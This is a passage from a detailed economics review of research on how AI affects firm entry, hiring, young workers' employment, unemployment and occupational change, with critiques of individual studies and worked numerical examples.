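Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, began a project at the University of Chicago to measure exposure in this second sense. In their first data, which ended in the third quarter of 2023, new firms had already increased significantly in more exposed industries. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a dissertation on the same question, uses language models to score how much AI can help with early tasks, drawing on handbooks and case studies for entrepreneurs. Firm formation rose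 by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in the industries where AI could help most. The dissertation's evidence favors cheaper experimentation as the reason, and it finds no support for the alternatives that investors moved money into these industries or that AI made up for skills the founders lacked.

Esposito and Zhang also tried this measure on the 27 industries for which they had both a published score and establishment data. Industries where AI helps founders had gained about 5 or 6 percent more jobs at newly opened establishments since late 2022, but the standard error was about as large. The test was too small to confirm or rule out an effect on payrolls.

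The largest estimate comes from *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026), which measures exposure by the tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and compares industries above and below the median. After 2022, the number of new firms rose by over 20 percent more in the exposed group. These firms were small. In a separate sample, startups in exposed fields had nearly 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year. Even so, total employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent in exposed industries relative to less exposed ones, and average earnings at these young firms rose by about 5 percent. Employment at older firms did not change significantly.

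This is compatible with finding no difference in the establishment flows, because very young firms employ few people. If they hold 4 percent of an industry's jobs, a 7.4 percent rise in their employment adds 0.3 percent to the industry's total, far less than the standard error of 0.98 in the industry comparison. Bena and colleagues describe the result as net employment growth for the industry, but a decline of a few tenths of a percent at older firms would be enough to reverse it.

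Bena and colleagues also argue that new firms should respond to a technology before established ones, because founders act on their expectations and have no old organization to rebuild. Their estimated effect becomes significant in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the delay in Esposito and Zhang's model if the delay falls mainly between founding a company and hiring for it. In that case, the earliest sign of new work would be the number of businesses people try to start, which would rise well before any count of jobs.

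The Census Bureau counts applications for the tax number that a business needs before it can pay wages. Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024), at the Census Bureau, searched the text of these applications for businesses that planned to develop or use AI. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of such applications jumped in 2023 and that these applicants were more likely than others to become employers.

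*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) compares business applications in October 2022 and March 2026 across 19 sectors. Applications rose by 46 percent in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7 percent in construction, which has low exposure. On the paper's exposure index, which runs from about −2 for agriculture to +2 for finance, each additional point was associated with 15 percentage points more growth in applications. Finance was an exception, with growth of only 7 percent despite its high exposure. The pattern appeared briefly in early 2023, faded for about a year, and became persistent only from the spring of 2024. Across 83 narrower industries, it holds only when larger industries are given more weight.

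Many of these businesses may never employ anyone. Total applications surged after 2024, but applications that stated a plan to pay wages declined. The decline was smaller in exposed sectors, so the relative pattern was the same, but fewer planned employers is a poor sign for job creation. Gallacher suggests that AI may be shifting business entry toward people who work alone.

Evidence from China points the same way. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas by their residents' AI skills before ChatGPT. Areas with more of those skills had a sharp and lasting rise in new firms after its release, adding about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of national entry. New firms had fewer shareholders, and repeat founders started smaller firms than before. Areas strong in other kinds of innovation had no comparable surge, which makes a general boom in innovative places a less likely explanation.

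Net employment also depends on whether existing firms grow or shrink. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses online professional profiles to follow 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. A startup with all its tasks exposed to AI would have cut employment by 8 percent, and the fall began within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. The average startup had just under a third of its tasks exposed, so its cut was about 3 percent. Most of the fall came from people leaving rather than slower hiring, and about half of those who left took some six months to find new work.

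Gupta and colleagues then grouped the startups by industry and state. In the more exposed markets, the number of startups founded each quarter rose by about 6 percent and employment at new startups rose by about 5 percent. Total startup employment fell by 0.5 percent, which is not statistically different from zero. Someone looking only at that total would have missed both the contraction and the new firms. The sample consists of companies that might attract venture capital, so the results are a clear example of offsetting flows in one small part of the economy, not an estimate for the whole.

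### Work that reaches the records late

Establishment counts leave out founders without employees. Esposito and Zhang note that the number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, after growing 2.1 percent in 2023. Private payroll jobs rose by a net 0.89 million in 2024, according to the establishment flows. Most businesses without employees are part-time, and the count does not distinguish those related to AI. Still, the increase is large enough that it is risky to treat payroll jobs as a full record of new work.

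Esposito and Zhang propose a statistic that would compare new work with lost work directly, which they call the net reinstatement ratio. Reinstatement is the economists' term for the creation of new tasks for people after machines have taken over old ones. The ratio is:

R = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced from established work

Displaced and new hours are both measured from the same base year. If AI removed 1,000 paid hours a week from accounting offices while new services provided 800, the ratio of new to displaced hours would be 0.8 and paid work would have shrunk. Job titles and postings can help identify the new activities. Displaced hours are harder to measure because one has to estimate how long people would have worked on those tasks without AI.

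Esposito and Zhang estimate that in 2018, job titles added since 1990 accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers. Occupations that shrank between 1990 and 2018 lost the equivalent of 11.1 million, so the ratio of new work to lost work was 2.92. If growing more slowly than total employment also counts as a loss, the loss rises to 29.6 million and the ratio falls to 1.09. The choice of measure changes the ratio nearly threefold, and neither measure isolates losses caused by automation. The ratio is worth measuring, but nobody can yet calculate it reliably for AI.

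Delays in recording new work create another problem. In their simulated economy, where AI's gains spread over seven years, Esposito and Zhang assumed that statisticians record hours in existing work immediately but hours in new work only after a delay. This delay represents the time before a founder's, contractor's or freelancer's work becomes a payroll job.

| Average delay in recording new work | Deepest recorded fall in paid hours | Recorded recovery after |
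|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 6.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.60% | 7.7 years |
| 2 years | 0.84% | 9.3 years |
| 3 years | 0.99% | 11.7 years |

The simulated economy is the same in every row. With an average delay of three years, the apparent loss is more than four times the true one, and the recovery seems to come almost five years later than it does. The delays are assumptions, and nobody has measured the actual delay. But early figures will tend to exaggerate the net loss, because employers report a job cut in their next quarterly return, whereas new work enters the returns only once someone has become an employee.

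### Adopters and their competitors

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing industries by their exposure to AI, without data on who used it. Other researchers follow firms that adopted a technology and often find that those firms grow. The use of robots in French factories shows why that finding can mislead.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, identified 598 firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, out of 55,390 French manufacturers. These firms accounted for about a fifth of manufacturing employment. After adopting robots, they became more productive and added workers, although production workers became a smaller share of their staff. Their competitors lost jobs because robots lowered the adopters' costs and let them take business away. At the industry level, greater robot adoption was associated with lower employment, so a study of the adopters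 alone could have misleadingly suggested that robots increased employment overall.

The closest current counterpart is *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), by economists at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and payment software, and Revelio Labs, which compiles employment data from online profiles. The study linked payments to AI suppliers with monthly headcounts at 21,559 American firms. A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee formed the high-intensity group, which averaged about $34 per employee a month, against about $3 for the rest.

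Adopters had been growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI, so Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms in the same intensity group that had not yet adopted AI but later did. Over the first 24 months after adoption, headcount at high-intensity adopters was 10.2 percent higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12.0 percent higher. Headcount at low-intensity adopters was 0.6 percent lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

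The finding is uncertain even for adopters. High-intensity adopters already differed significantly from their comparison firms in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months checked, so some of the gap may have existed before adoption. Expected growth may also lead a company both to buy more AI and to hire more people. The gain was significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies.

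The high-intensity firms were also small, averaging 27 employees, compared with 193 at low-intensity adopters. Multiplying the number of firms by average headcount gives about 44,000 employees in the 1,664 high-intensity firms and 768,000 in the 3,969 low-intensity ones. A 10.2 percent gain in the first group is about 4,500 jobs, and a 0.6 percent loss in the second is about 4,600. This calculation is crude, since the study weights every firm equally and the loss is well within the margin of error. But it shows that a large percentage gain at high-intensity firms need not mean a gain among adopters as a whole.

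The effect on competitors is a separate problem that better data on adopters would not solve. In the invented example below, an adopter and its rival each start with 100 employees, and in every case the adopter ends about 10 percent larger than its rival.

| What happens | Adopter | Rival | Jobs created | Jobs destroyed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter finds new customers | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
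| Some customers switch to the adopter | 105 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Customers switch, and AI serves them without extra staff | 100 | 91 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

A study that measures the employment gap between an adopting firm and its competitor gives nearly the same answer whether total employment rises, stays level or falls. Counting job creation and destruction across both firms distinguishes the three cases. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their results run counter to predictions of broad job loss, but their comparison cannot support that conclusion because it does not measure what happened to the adopters' competitors.

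Companies that adopt AI do not always add jobs faster than others. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) compares 1,296 adopters among listed companies around the world with similar companies that had not adopted. A company counted as an adopter once its calls with investors had described actual use of AI in two consecutive quarters. After ChatGPT's release, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters, with a standard error of 0.3. Before the release, the difference was half as large and not statistically significant. Talking to investors about AI is a looser sign of adoption than paying for it, and managers who plan to cut staff may be more likely to mention it. Company size could also explain the contrast with Ramp's result, since a company of 27 people that gets more done may expand, while a large one in a mature market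 may need fewer workers.

Industries are a better unit than firms for measuring the net effect because an industry includes most of an adopter's rivals, though customers can also move between industries. Esposito and Zhang estimate that, across all establishments, employment was 0.85 percent lower by March 2026 in industries one standard deviation more exposed. The standard error is 0.98, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of nearly 3 percent to a gain of about 1 percent.

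## Hires, separations and moves between jobs

Esposito and Zhang expected AI to affect the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs before it affected an industry's payroll. Hiring has weakened since 2022 for almost every kind of worker, so the national figures cannot show how much AI contributed. The table gives monthly flows in millions, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers.

| Flow | Average month in 2022 | October 2026 |
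|---|---|---|
| Hires | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Quits | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| All separations | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Employers hired about a sixth fewer people in October 2026 than in a typical month of 2022, even though payrolls had grown. Quits fell by more than a fifth. Layoffs rose a little but stayed below the pre-pandemic norm of about 1.8 million a month. Economists call this a low-hire, low-fire market, and it resembles a hiring freeze. Hiring rose slightly in 2026, from an average of a little over 5 million a month in 2025.

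A hiring slump, whatever its cause, hurts people without jobs more than employees, who can stay in their current jobs until hiring recovers. New graduates cannot start a career until someone hires them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* identifies the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. Detecting any effect of AI requires comparing workers in AI-exposed occupations with other workers.

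### Scoring the people in a household survey

Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made that comparison for the whole labor force in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They started with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Interviewers return to the same people in consecutive months, so researchers can see who found work, who lost a job and who changed employer.

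Ahn and Carollo gave each person two scores. The exposure score is based on the person's occupation and resembles Esposito and Zhang's measure for industries, which is the share of tasks that AI could help someone do in half the time. The exposure score is zero for janitors, 38 percent for registered nurses, 56 percent for accountants and 87 percent for software developers.

The adoption score is the share of an industry's job advertisements in a given period that ask for skills in AI or machine learning. It was about 6 percent in computer services and 0.2 percent in restaurants. The score is measured by industry because the people who install AI are often not the people it replaces. A bank might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that does the work of its customer service staff, and its advertisements would then mention AI only for the engineers.

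Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to AI adoption. They describe what new recruits need, so they can miss AI that existing staff already use, and some mention AI only because the employer screens applicants with it. Still, the scores agree well with a Census Bureau survey of whether firms use AI.

Unemployed people get the scores of their last job. About a tenth of them had no usable occupation on record, and Ahn and Carollo filled about half of these gaps from the same person's other interviews. Those still without an occupation, mostly first-time job seekers, received the average scores of similar people with little work history. Leaving this group out barely changes the results.

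The table divides the labor force by whether each score is above or below its 2025 average. The flow rates are averages for January 2012 to May 2026, and the last column covers the period from the end of 2022 to May 2026.

| Exposure and adoption | Examples | Share of labor force | Job finding per month | Job loss per month | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Waiters, carpenters | 43% | 28.5% | 1.8% | +0.4 points |
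| Low, high | Power-line installers | 6% | 25.3% | 1.5% | Slightly lower |
| High, low | Hospital nurses, construction managers | 27% | 26.4% | 0.8% | About +0.5 points |
| High, high | Software developers, lawyers | 24% | 22.9% | 0.7% | Just under +1 point |

Workers with high scores on both measures have long been the least likely to lose their jobs and the slowest to find new ones. Their unemployment rate is still lower than that of waiters and carpenters, but it has risen more than twice as much since late 2022. Unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points among the most exposed 4 percent of the labor force, people in occupations where AI could speed up at least three quarters of the tasks. This is unusual because these workers' unemployment normally responds less to the business cycle than other people's.

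### Slower job finding or more job loss

Ahn and Carollo attribute the rise in unemployment mainly to slower job finding. After 2022 the job-finding rate fell steadily for workers with high exposure and high adoption, and much less for the other three groups, while job loss changed by similar amounts in all four groups. Under the steady-state formula, if monthly job loss in the high-exposure, high-adoption group stayed at 0.7 percent, its job-finding rate would have to drop from about 23 to about 17 percent to raise its unemployment rate by 0.9 percentage points.

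By the same arithmetic, if the monthly rate of job loss in a group rose from 0.7 to 0.8 percent, the group's steady-state unemployment rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Such a rise in job loss is easy to overlook on a chart scaled to include waiters and laborers. Ahn and Carollo report that job loss edged up among highly exposed workers in 2025 and 2026, so the conclusion that AI affects employment through hiring and not through layoffs is less secure than it appears from the charts.

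Among unemployed people who had lost a job permanently, the share from high-exposure, high-adoption work rose from 22 percent in 2022 to 30 percent in 2025–26. Among those aged 55 to 64 with a college degree, it rose from 39 to 56 percent. Ahn and Carollo read this as a sign that AI raised job losses among older graduates too. But these are shares of the people still searching, so they would also rise if people from this work took longer to find new jobs, even if no more of them had lost their jobs.

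The survey's small sample limits what can be concluded about the most exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo's estimates for 2023 onward use about 44,000 monthly observations of unemployed people, or roughly 1,100 a month. Only some 40 or 50 of those would come from the most exposed 4 percent of the labor force, and about ten of them would find work in a given month. Twelve-month averages smooth the series, but the 1.4-point rise in this group's unemployment is still based on few people. The larger group with high exposure and high adoption, which contributes perhaps 200 unemployed people a month, is a safer basis for conclusions.

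Vacancies and pay also suggest that employers wanted fewer highly exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo estimated vacancies per unemployed person for each group by dividing each industry's job openings among occupations in proportion to online advertisements. The ratio for low-exposure workers returned to about its pre-pandemic level, while the ratio for high-exposure workers has been below it since 2023. Before 2023, hourly wages grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of extra exposure, but since then the advantage has been about half that. If highly exposed workers had merely become choosier about jobs, their pay would probably have held up better.

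### Staying put while the job changes

The survey also asks people who worked in both months whether they still have the same employer. On average, about 1.9 percent of workers in high-exposure, high-adoption jobs change employer each month, compared with 2.6 percent of workers in jobs that are low on both measures. Since 2022 this rate has fallen for everyone, and most for highly exposed workers. In the second half of 2025 it began to recover for other workers but kept falling for the most exposed group.

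People who stayed with their employer also report whether their usual activities at work have changed since last month. About 1.1 percent say yes in an average month. This share was similar at all levels of exposure through 2024, but from 2025 it rose noticeably faster for the most exposed workers than for others.

This is one of the few measures that can detect AI changing people's work while they stay in their jobs. For example, clerks retrained to check an AI system's output could report new activities. The evidence is thin, though, because at the average rate only about fourteen people a month in the survey's most exposed group would report such a change, and people may differ in what they count as one. The rise is also much less pronounced in the larger group with high exposure and high adoption. Ahn and Carollo conclude that firms are reorganizing tasks more than they are replacing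 workers, but these answers support that only weakly.

### The spread of people's chances

If AI makes it hard for some people to find work and leaves others unaffected, unemployed people's chances of finding a job should become more unequal. Ahn and Carollo measured this with a hirability index, an estimate of each unemployed person's chance of finding a job within a month. They estimated how that chance varied from 2023 onward with AI exposure, AI adoption, age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per job seeker in the person's occupation. They then applied the result to everyone in the survey since 2012.

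Other things equal, an unemployed person from a high-exposure, high-adoption job was 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in a month than someone from a job that was low on both. For people from high-exposure, low-adoption jobs, the gap was 2.3 points. Workers from low-exposure jobs in high-adoption industries were 7.6 points more likely to find work, although this group is small and the estimate imprecise. These figures compare groups of people and do not measure change over time. The unadjusted gap between the groups high on both and low on both was 5.6 points over the whole period since 2012, so much of the 7.7-point gap must have existed before ChatGPT.

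The standard deviation of the index was roughly flat until 2023 and then rose. The AI scores added 0.5 percentage points to it in late 2022 and 1.3 by May 2026. Without the AI scores, it hardly changed. An equivalent index for the chance of losing a job did not widen comparably.

Ahn and Carollo take this as evidence that AI is the main reason people's job prospects are diverging, but their method made that result likely from the start. They estimated the link between AI scores and job finding once, from data for 2023 onward, and applied it to every month. The index can therefore widen only if the characteristics of unemployed people become more varied. One of those characteristics, the adoption score, changed sharply in 2024 and 2025, when many more job advertisements began to mention AI. A jump in such mentions would widen the index even if nobody's actual chance of finding work had changed.

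### About 0.2 points on the natural rate

The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that would remain after the effects of booms and recessions had passed. Ahn and Carollo estimated AI's effect on it in two ways. The first uses the spread of the hirability index. If job seekers' chances differ widely, many of them are looking for work where employers have little to offer, and unemployment is higher than it would be if they could move easily. Their formula for the extra unemployment is approximately:

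ΔSU ≈ U ÷ (α × f × √(2π)) × Δσ

Here ΔSU is the change in structural unemployment, the part caused by such mismatch. U is the initial unemployment rate, which they set at 4 percent, f is the monthly job-finding rate, set at 0.3, and Δσ is the increase in the spread that they attribute to AI, 0.008. The remaining term, α, is the percentage by which job finding rises when vacancies per job seeker rise by 1 percent. With α at 0.3, their preferred value, ΔSU is 4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 × 2.51) × 0.008, or 0.14 percentage points. With α at 0.5, it is 0.09. Because Δσ comes from the hirability index, doubts about the index apply to this estimate too.

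Ahn and Carollo's second method, which does not depend on the index, splits job finding and job loss in each of the four groups into a slow trend, a business cycle and noise, then puts the trends into the steady-state formula. The natural rate for the whole labor force rose by about 0.2 percentage points between the end of 2022 and mid-2026. Workers with high exposure and high adoption accounted for 0.12 points of the rise, and those with high exposure and low adoption for 0.05. Workers with low exposure and low adoption accounted for another 0.05, which Ahn and Carollo suggest might reflect immigration or supply shocks. In a labor force of about 170 million, 0.2 points is about 340,000 people.

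The margins of error for each group are wide, and Ahn and Carollo describe the result as an upside risk to the natural rate. They fixed the length of a business cycle at three years because their data were too short to estimate it. The hiring slump has lasted longer than that, so if it is cyclical, the model will tend to count part of it as a lasting trend. They also acknowledge that employers may have been holding back until they knew more about the economy and about what AI could do. In the first half of 2026, job finding and job switching recovered somewhat among workers with high exposure and high adoption, as one would expect if some of the caution was temporary.

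### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed individual firms using LinkedIn résumés and nearly 200 million job advertisements from Revelio Labs. Data on firms can show which employers stopped hiring, which a household survey cannot. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least once for someone to build generative AI into a firm's operations. A keyword search found 603,152 advertisements that mentioned the technology, and a language model identified 131,845 of them as advertisements for this kind of job. Only 10,433 of the 281,111 firms were adopters, but they averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms.

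Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued to rise. The fall was steeper in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Because résumés list start and end dates, Hosseini and Lichtinger could divide the decline in junior employment into hires, separations and promotions. After the start of 2023, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison with other firms would predict, and lost 1.1 fewer to separations. Promotions out of junior jobs rose by 0.03 percentage points from a base of 0.8 percent, too little to matter. The net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter over nine quarters comes to about 26 people, or about 12 percent of the average adopter's roughly 226 juniors. This is reasonably close to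 the 9 percent fall that they estimated separately.

The paper's estimate that hiring fell by about 80 percent is misleading because it compares the 4.0 missing hires with an average of 5.1 junior hires a quarter across all firms, most of which are small. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so a better estimate of the drop is about 25 percent.

Counting hires instead of using percentages can also make a general downturn look like an effect of AI. Suppose that every firm had cut junior hiring by 10 percent because of a weak economy. An adopter would have made about 1.5 fewer junior hires a quarter and the average non-adopter only 0.4 fewer, so the comparison would show a loss of 1.1 hires even if AI had no effect. Some of the 4.0 probably arose this way. The 9 percent fall in junior employment avoids this problem because Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated it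 in proportional terms.

The gap opened in the first quarter of 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to install AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT led employers to stop filling junior posts they expected AI would soon make unnecessary. But when the researchers lined firms up by the date they first advertised for someone to install AI, junior employment did not decline until about two quarters after that date. It was down 8 percent after eight quarters. That sequence looks more like a response to adoption than to expectations, but the data are not enough to tell which mattered more.

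The finding also conflicts with the Ramp study, in which entry-level staff grew faster at firms that spent heavily on AI than at comparable firms. Firm size may explain part of the difference, since the heavy spenders were small. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also be more likely to be planning a reorganization than firms that buy AI subscriptions. Neither study measures total junior hiring in the economy, and juniors whom adopters turned away may have found work elsewhere.

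### Young workers in administrative records

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used Census Bureau data that link nearly all private employers to their workers through payroll records. The paper compares 22-to-24-year-olds in the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. Hiring of young workers in the most exposed group fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Ten quarters later, their employment was 12 percent lower, mainly because of the fall in hiring, while young workers' employment in less exposed industries remained stable.

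The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this does not mean that employers were hiring as many young people as before. The hiring rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had shrunk. The invented figures below show the effect for an industry that normally has 100 young workers, hires 25 a quarter and loses 25% of its young staff each quarter. Hires then fall to 22 a quarter and stay there.

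| Quarters after hires fall | Young workers | Hires per quarter | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 25 | 25.0% |
| 0 | 100 | 22 | 22.0% |
| 2 | 94.8 | 22 | 23.2% |
| 4 | 91.8 | 22 | 24.0% |
| 10 | 88.7 | 22 | 24.8% |

After ten quarters, the hiring rate is almost back to normal, even though employment is 11 percent lower and the number of hires has not recovered at all. For early detection, the hiring rate is therefore most informative in the first year or so after a change, and the number of hires is a better guide after that.

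Other details in *You're (not) Hired* point to an effect on hiring specifically. Replacement hires, which fill the posts of people who have left, dropped abruptly for young workers relative to older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT was released. The pattern appeared in most sectors. But comparisons with older workers also show some shifts in employment, hiring and separations around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible explanations. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative employment decline. The records give a worker's industry but not their occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed to AI.

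Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same Census data and found that the division of employment changes between hiring and separations depends on how a hire is defined. Hires can include everyone who started work during a quarter or only those still on the payroll when it ended. People who start and leave within the same quarter count as both hires and separations under the broader definition, and as neither under the narrower one. Both definitions give the same change in employment.

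The two definitions can tell opposite stories, as these invented numbers for an employer with 100 workers show.

| | Ordinary quarter | Later quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| All separations | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Hires still employed at quarter's end | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Separations of people employed at quarter's start | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Change in employment, either way | 0 | −2 | −2 |

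A reader who used all hires and separations would conclude that hiring had slumped and fewer people were leaving, while one who used the narrower definitions would conclude that hiring was steady and established workers were losing or leaving their jobs in greater numbers. The results differ because fewer people started and left a job within the same quarter, and such short jobs may have little to do with AI.

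Part of the relative decline of young workers in exposed industries came from lower numbers of hires who stayed to the end of the quarter, but the rates of hiring relative to employment did not fall in the same comparison. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that these data cannot distinguish barriers to entry from changes affecting young people already employed. They also found similar relative declines after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

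### Getting in from outside the workforce

Many young people go straight from college into a job and never count as unemployed. Ahn and Carollo's main results leave out these moves because people with no work history have no previous occupation to score.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, examines how often people aged 22 to 25 start a new job, and in what kind of occupation. Its measure of exposure combines what language models could do with what people use Claude for at work. A task counts only if people already use Claude for it often enough, and tasks people hand over entirely count twice as much as those they work on together with the model. Job starts among young people in exposed occupations fell by 14 percent relative to those in less exposed occupations. Unemployment did not rise systematically among workers in the most exposed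 occupations.

The 14 percent estimate is barely statistically significant. Young people who did not start an exposed job may have stayed in the jobs they had or chosen another career, and survey respondents sometimes misreport changes between interviews, which can create false job starts or hide real ones. The estimate also depends on how one company's users use AI, which may not match how the typical employer uses it. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected a chart of these job-start rates three days after publication because the labels for the most exposed and the unexposed groups were reversed.

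The Dallas Fed likewise found that employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer young people moved directly into work from outside the workforce. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding jobs were not the main cause. This helps reconcile the weak hiring of young people with Massenkoff and McCrory's finding on unemployment. A graduate who gives up on exposed jobs and returns to college, or takes a job in a restaurant, does not raise the unemployment rate of any exposed occupation.

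The job-finding rate of unemployed people, the most convenient monthly measure, misses an important part of newcomer hiring. Ahn and Carollo give some supporting evidence in an appendix, where they assign AI adoption scores to people outside the labor force. Among those linked to the industries with the highest AI adoption, moves into work or job search have declined over time. The two authors are cautious about these figures because they guessed many of the scores from age and education.

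### Evidence from countries where dismissal costs more

If employers cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, the pattern should be clearest where dismissing people is expensive. A French study by Palladino and colleagues (2026) looks at permanent contracts, which are costly for employers to end. According to Meng and Chen's summary, hiring and contract terminations were both lower for young people in highly exposed jobs. This would be expected from a hiring freeze, and it resembles the résumé data on American adopters, where junior hires and junior separations both fell. The French evidence is less conclusive because many young people there start on fixed-term contracts, and a count of permanent contracts leaves out jobs that employers cut by letting fixed-term contracts expire.

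Studies from Sweden and Denmark found different results. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Sweden's rules tend to protect long-serving staff when firms cut jobs, so young people's employment might have fallen there even without AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to employment records and found no decline in early-career employment linked to adoption.

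Dismissing workers is cheap in the United States, so one would expect layoffs to have jumped if AI could already do a junior employee's whole job at a fraction of the cost, but they have not. Employers may still find AI an incomplete substitute for people they have already trained, or they may be unsure enough about it to prefer slowing hiring, which is easier to reverse than layoffs.

### What a total of all flows would record

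An early-warning system designed to detect technological upheaval from a rise in total worker flows would have missed most of these changes and shown an unusually calm labor market. At the adopting firms in the résumé data, junior hires fell by 4.0 a quarter and junior separations by 1.1, a combined fall of 5.1. Across the whole economy, combined hires and separations fell from about 12.4 million a month in 2022 to 10.6 million in October 2026.

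The one exception is Ahn and Carollo's worker reallocation rate, which counts all moves between employment, unemployment and being outside the labor force, and divides them by the population. Since the arrival of language models, this rate has risen among highly exposed workers, most of all in the most exposed group. This can be consistent with a freeze, because the number of moves can rise while each unemployed person's chance of finding work falls. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 30 are unemployed and a quarter of them find work each month. That makes 7.5 moves into jobs. If unemployment rises to 44 people and only a fifth of them find work, there are 8.8 moves, because more people are searching.

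The rate also leaves out moves directly from one employer to another, which have fallen most for the same workers, and it includes moves into and out of the labor force, for which many of the AI scores are estimates. Such a total can therefore rise or fall in a hiring freeze, depending on which moves it counts. Two narrower measures are the number of young people hired into exposed occupations and the chance that an unemployed person from such an occupation finds work. If AI were causing the freeze, both should have fallen relative to less exposed work, and in most of the American data they did.

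## Changes of occupation

People who cannot enter or return to an exposed occupation usually end up in a different one, so a lasting hiring freeze should change what people do for a living. There are two easily confused measures of such changes, one net and one gross.

The net measure is the dissimilarity index, which compares the occupational mix at two dates:

D = ½ × Σ |s₁ − s₀|

Here s₀ and s₁ are an occupation's share of all workers at the first and second date, and the sum covers every occupation. Halving the sum avoids counting each shift twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The result equals the total share lost by occupations whose share fell.

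The gross measure is the switching rate, the share of workers who changed occupation between the two dates. The table starts from an invented workforce of 40 clerks, 40 salespeople and 20 technicians.

| What happens | Clerks | Salespeople | Technicians | Switching rate | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clerks become technicians, ten technicians become salespeople and ten salespeople become clerks | 40 | 40 | 20 | 30% | 0% |
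| Ten clerks become technicians | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten clerks retire and ten graduates start as technicians | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0% | 10% |

In the first case, nearly a third of the workforce has changed occupation, but the index is zero. In the last case, the mix has changed although nobody has switched. If careers last forty years, about a quarter of an occupation's members retire each decade. The occupation can therefore lose about a quarter of its jobs in ten years without any member moving to other work, if employers stop replacing retirees.

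### A century and a half of occupational change

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted American workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad occupational groups and calculated how much each group's share of employment changed in each decade since 1880. Churn is their term for the sum of the absolute changes in a decade. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment, which added 1.7 points to churn, and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which added 1.4 points. Churn in this sense is twice the dissimilarity index, which halves the sum.

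The three decades from 1940 to 1970 were the most disruptive. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced railroads, and office and professional work grew quickly. The 1990s and the 2010s, up to 2019, were among the calmest periods in the series, and the 2000s were not much more disruptive. During this calm period, one widely cited study estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of American jobs.

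*False Alarmism* (2017), by Atkinson and Wu, measures occupational change since 1850. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster technological change. For each decade, Atkinson and Wu compare each occupation's growth with the growth of all jobs, add up the differences regardless of sign, and divide by the number of jobs at the start. They did this twice, once with the occupational categories of 1950 and once with those of 2010.

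| Period | 1950 categories | 2010 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 60% | Not available |
| 1960s | Above 25% | 46% |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010 to 2015 | 6% | 10% |

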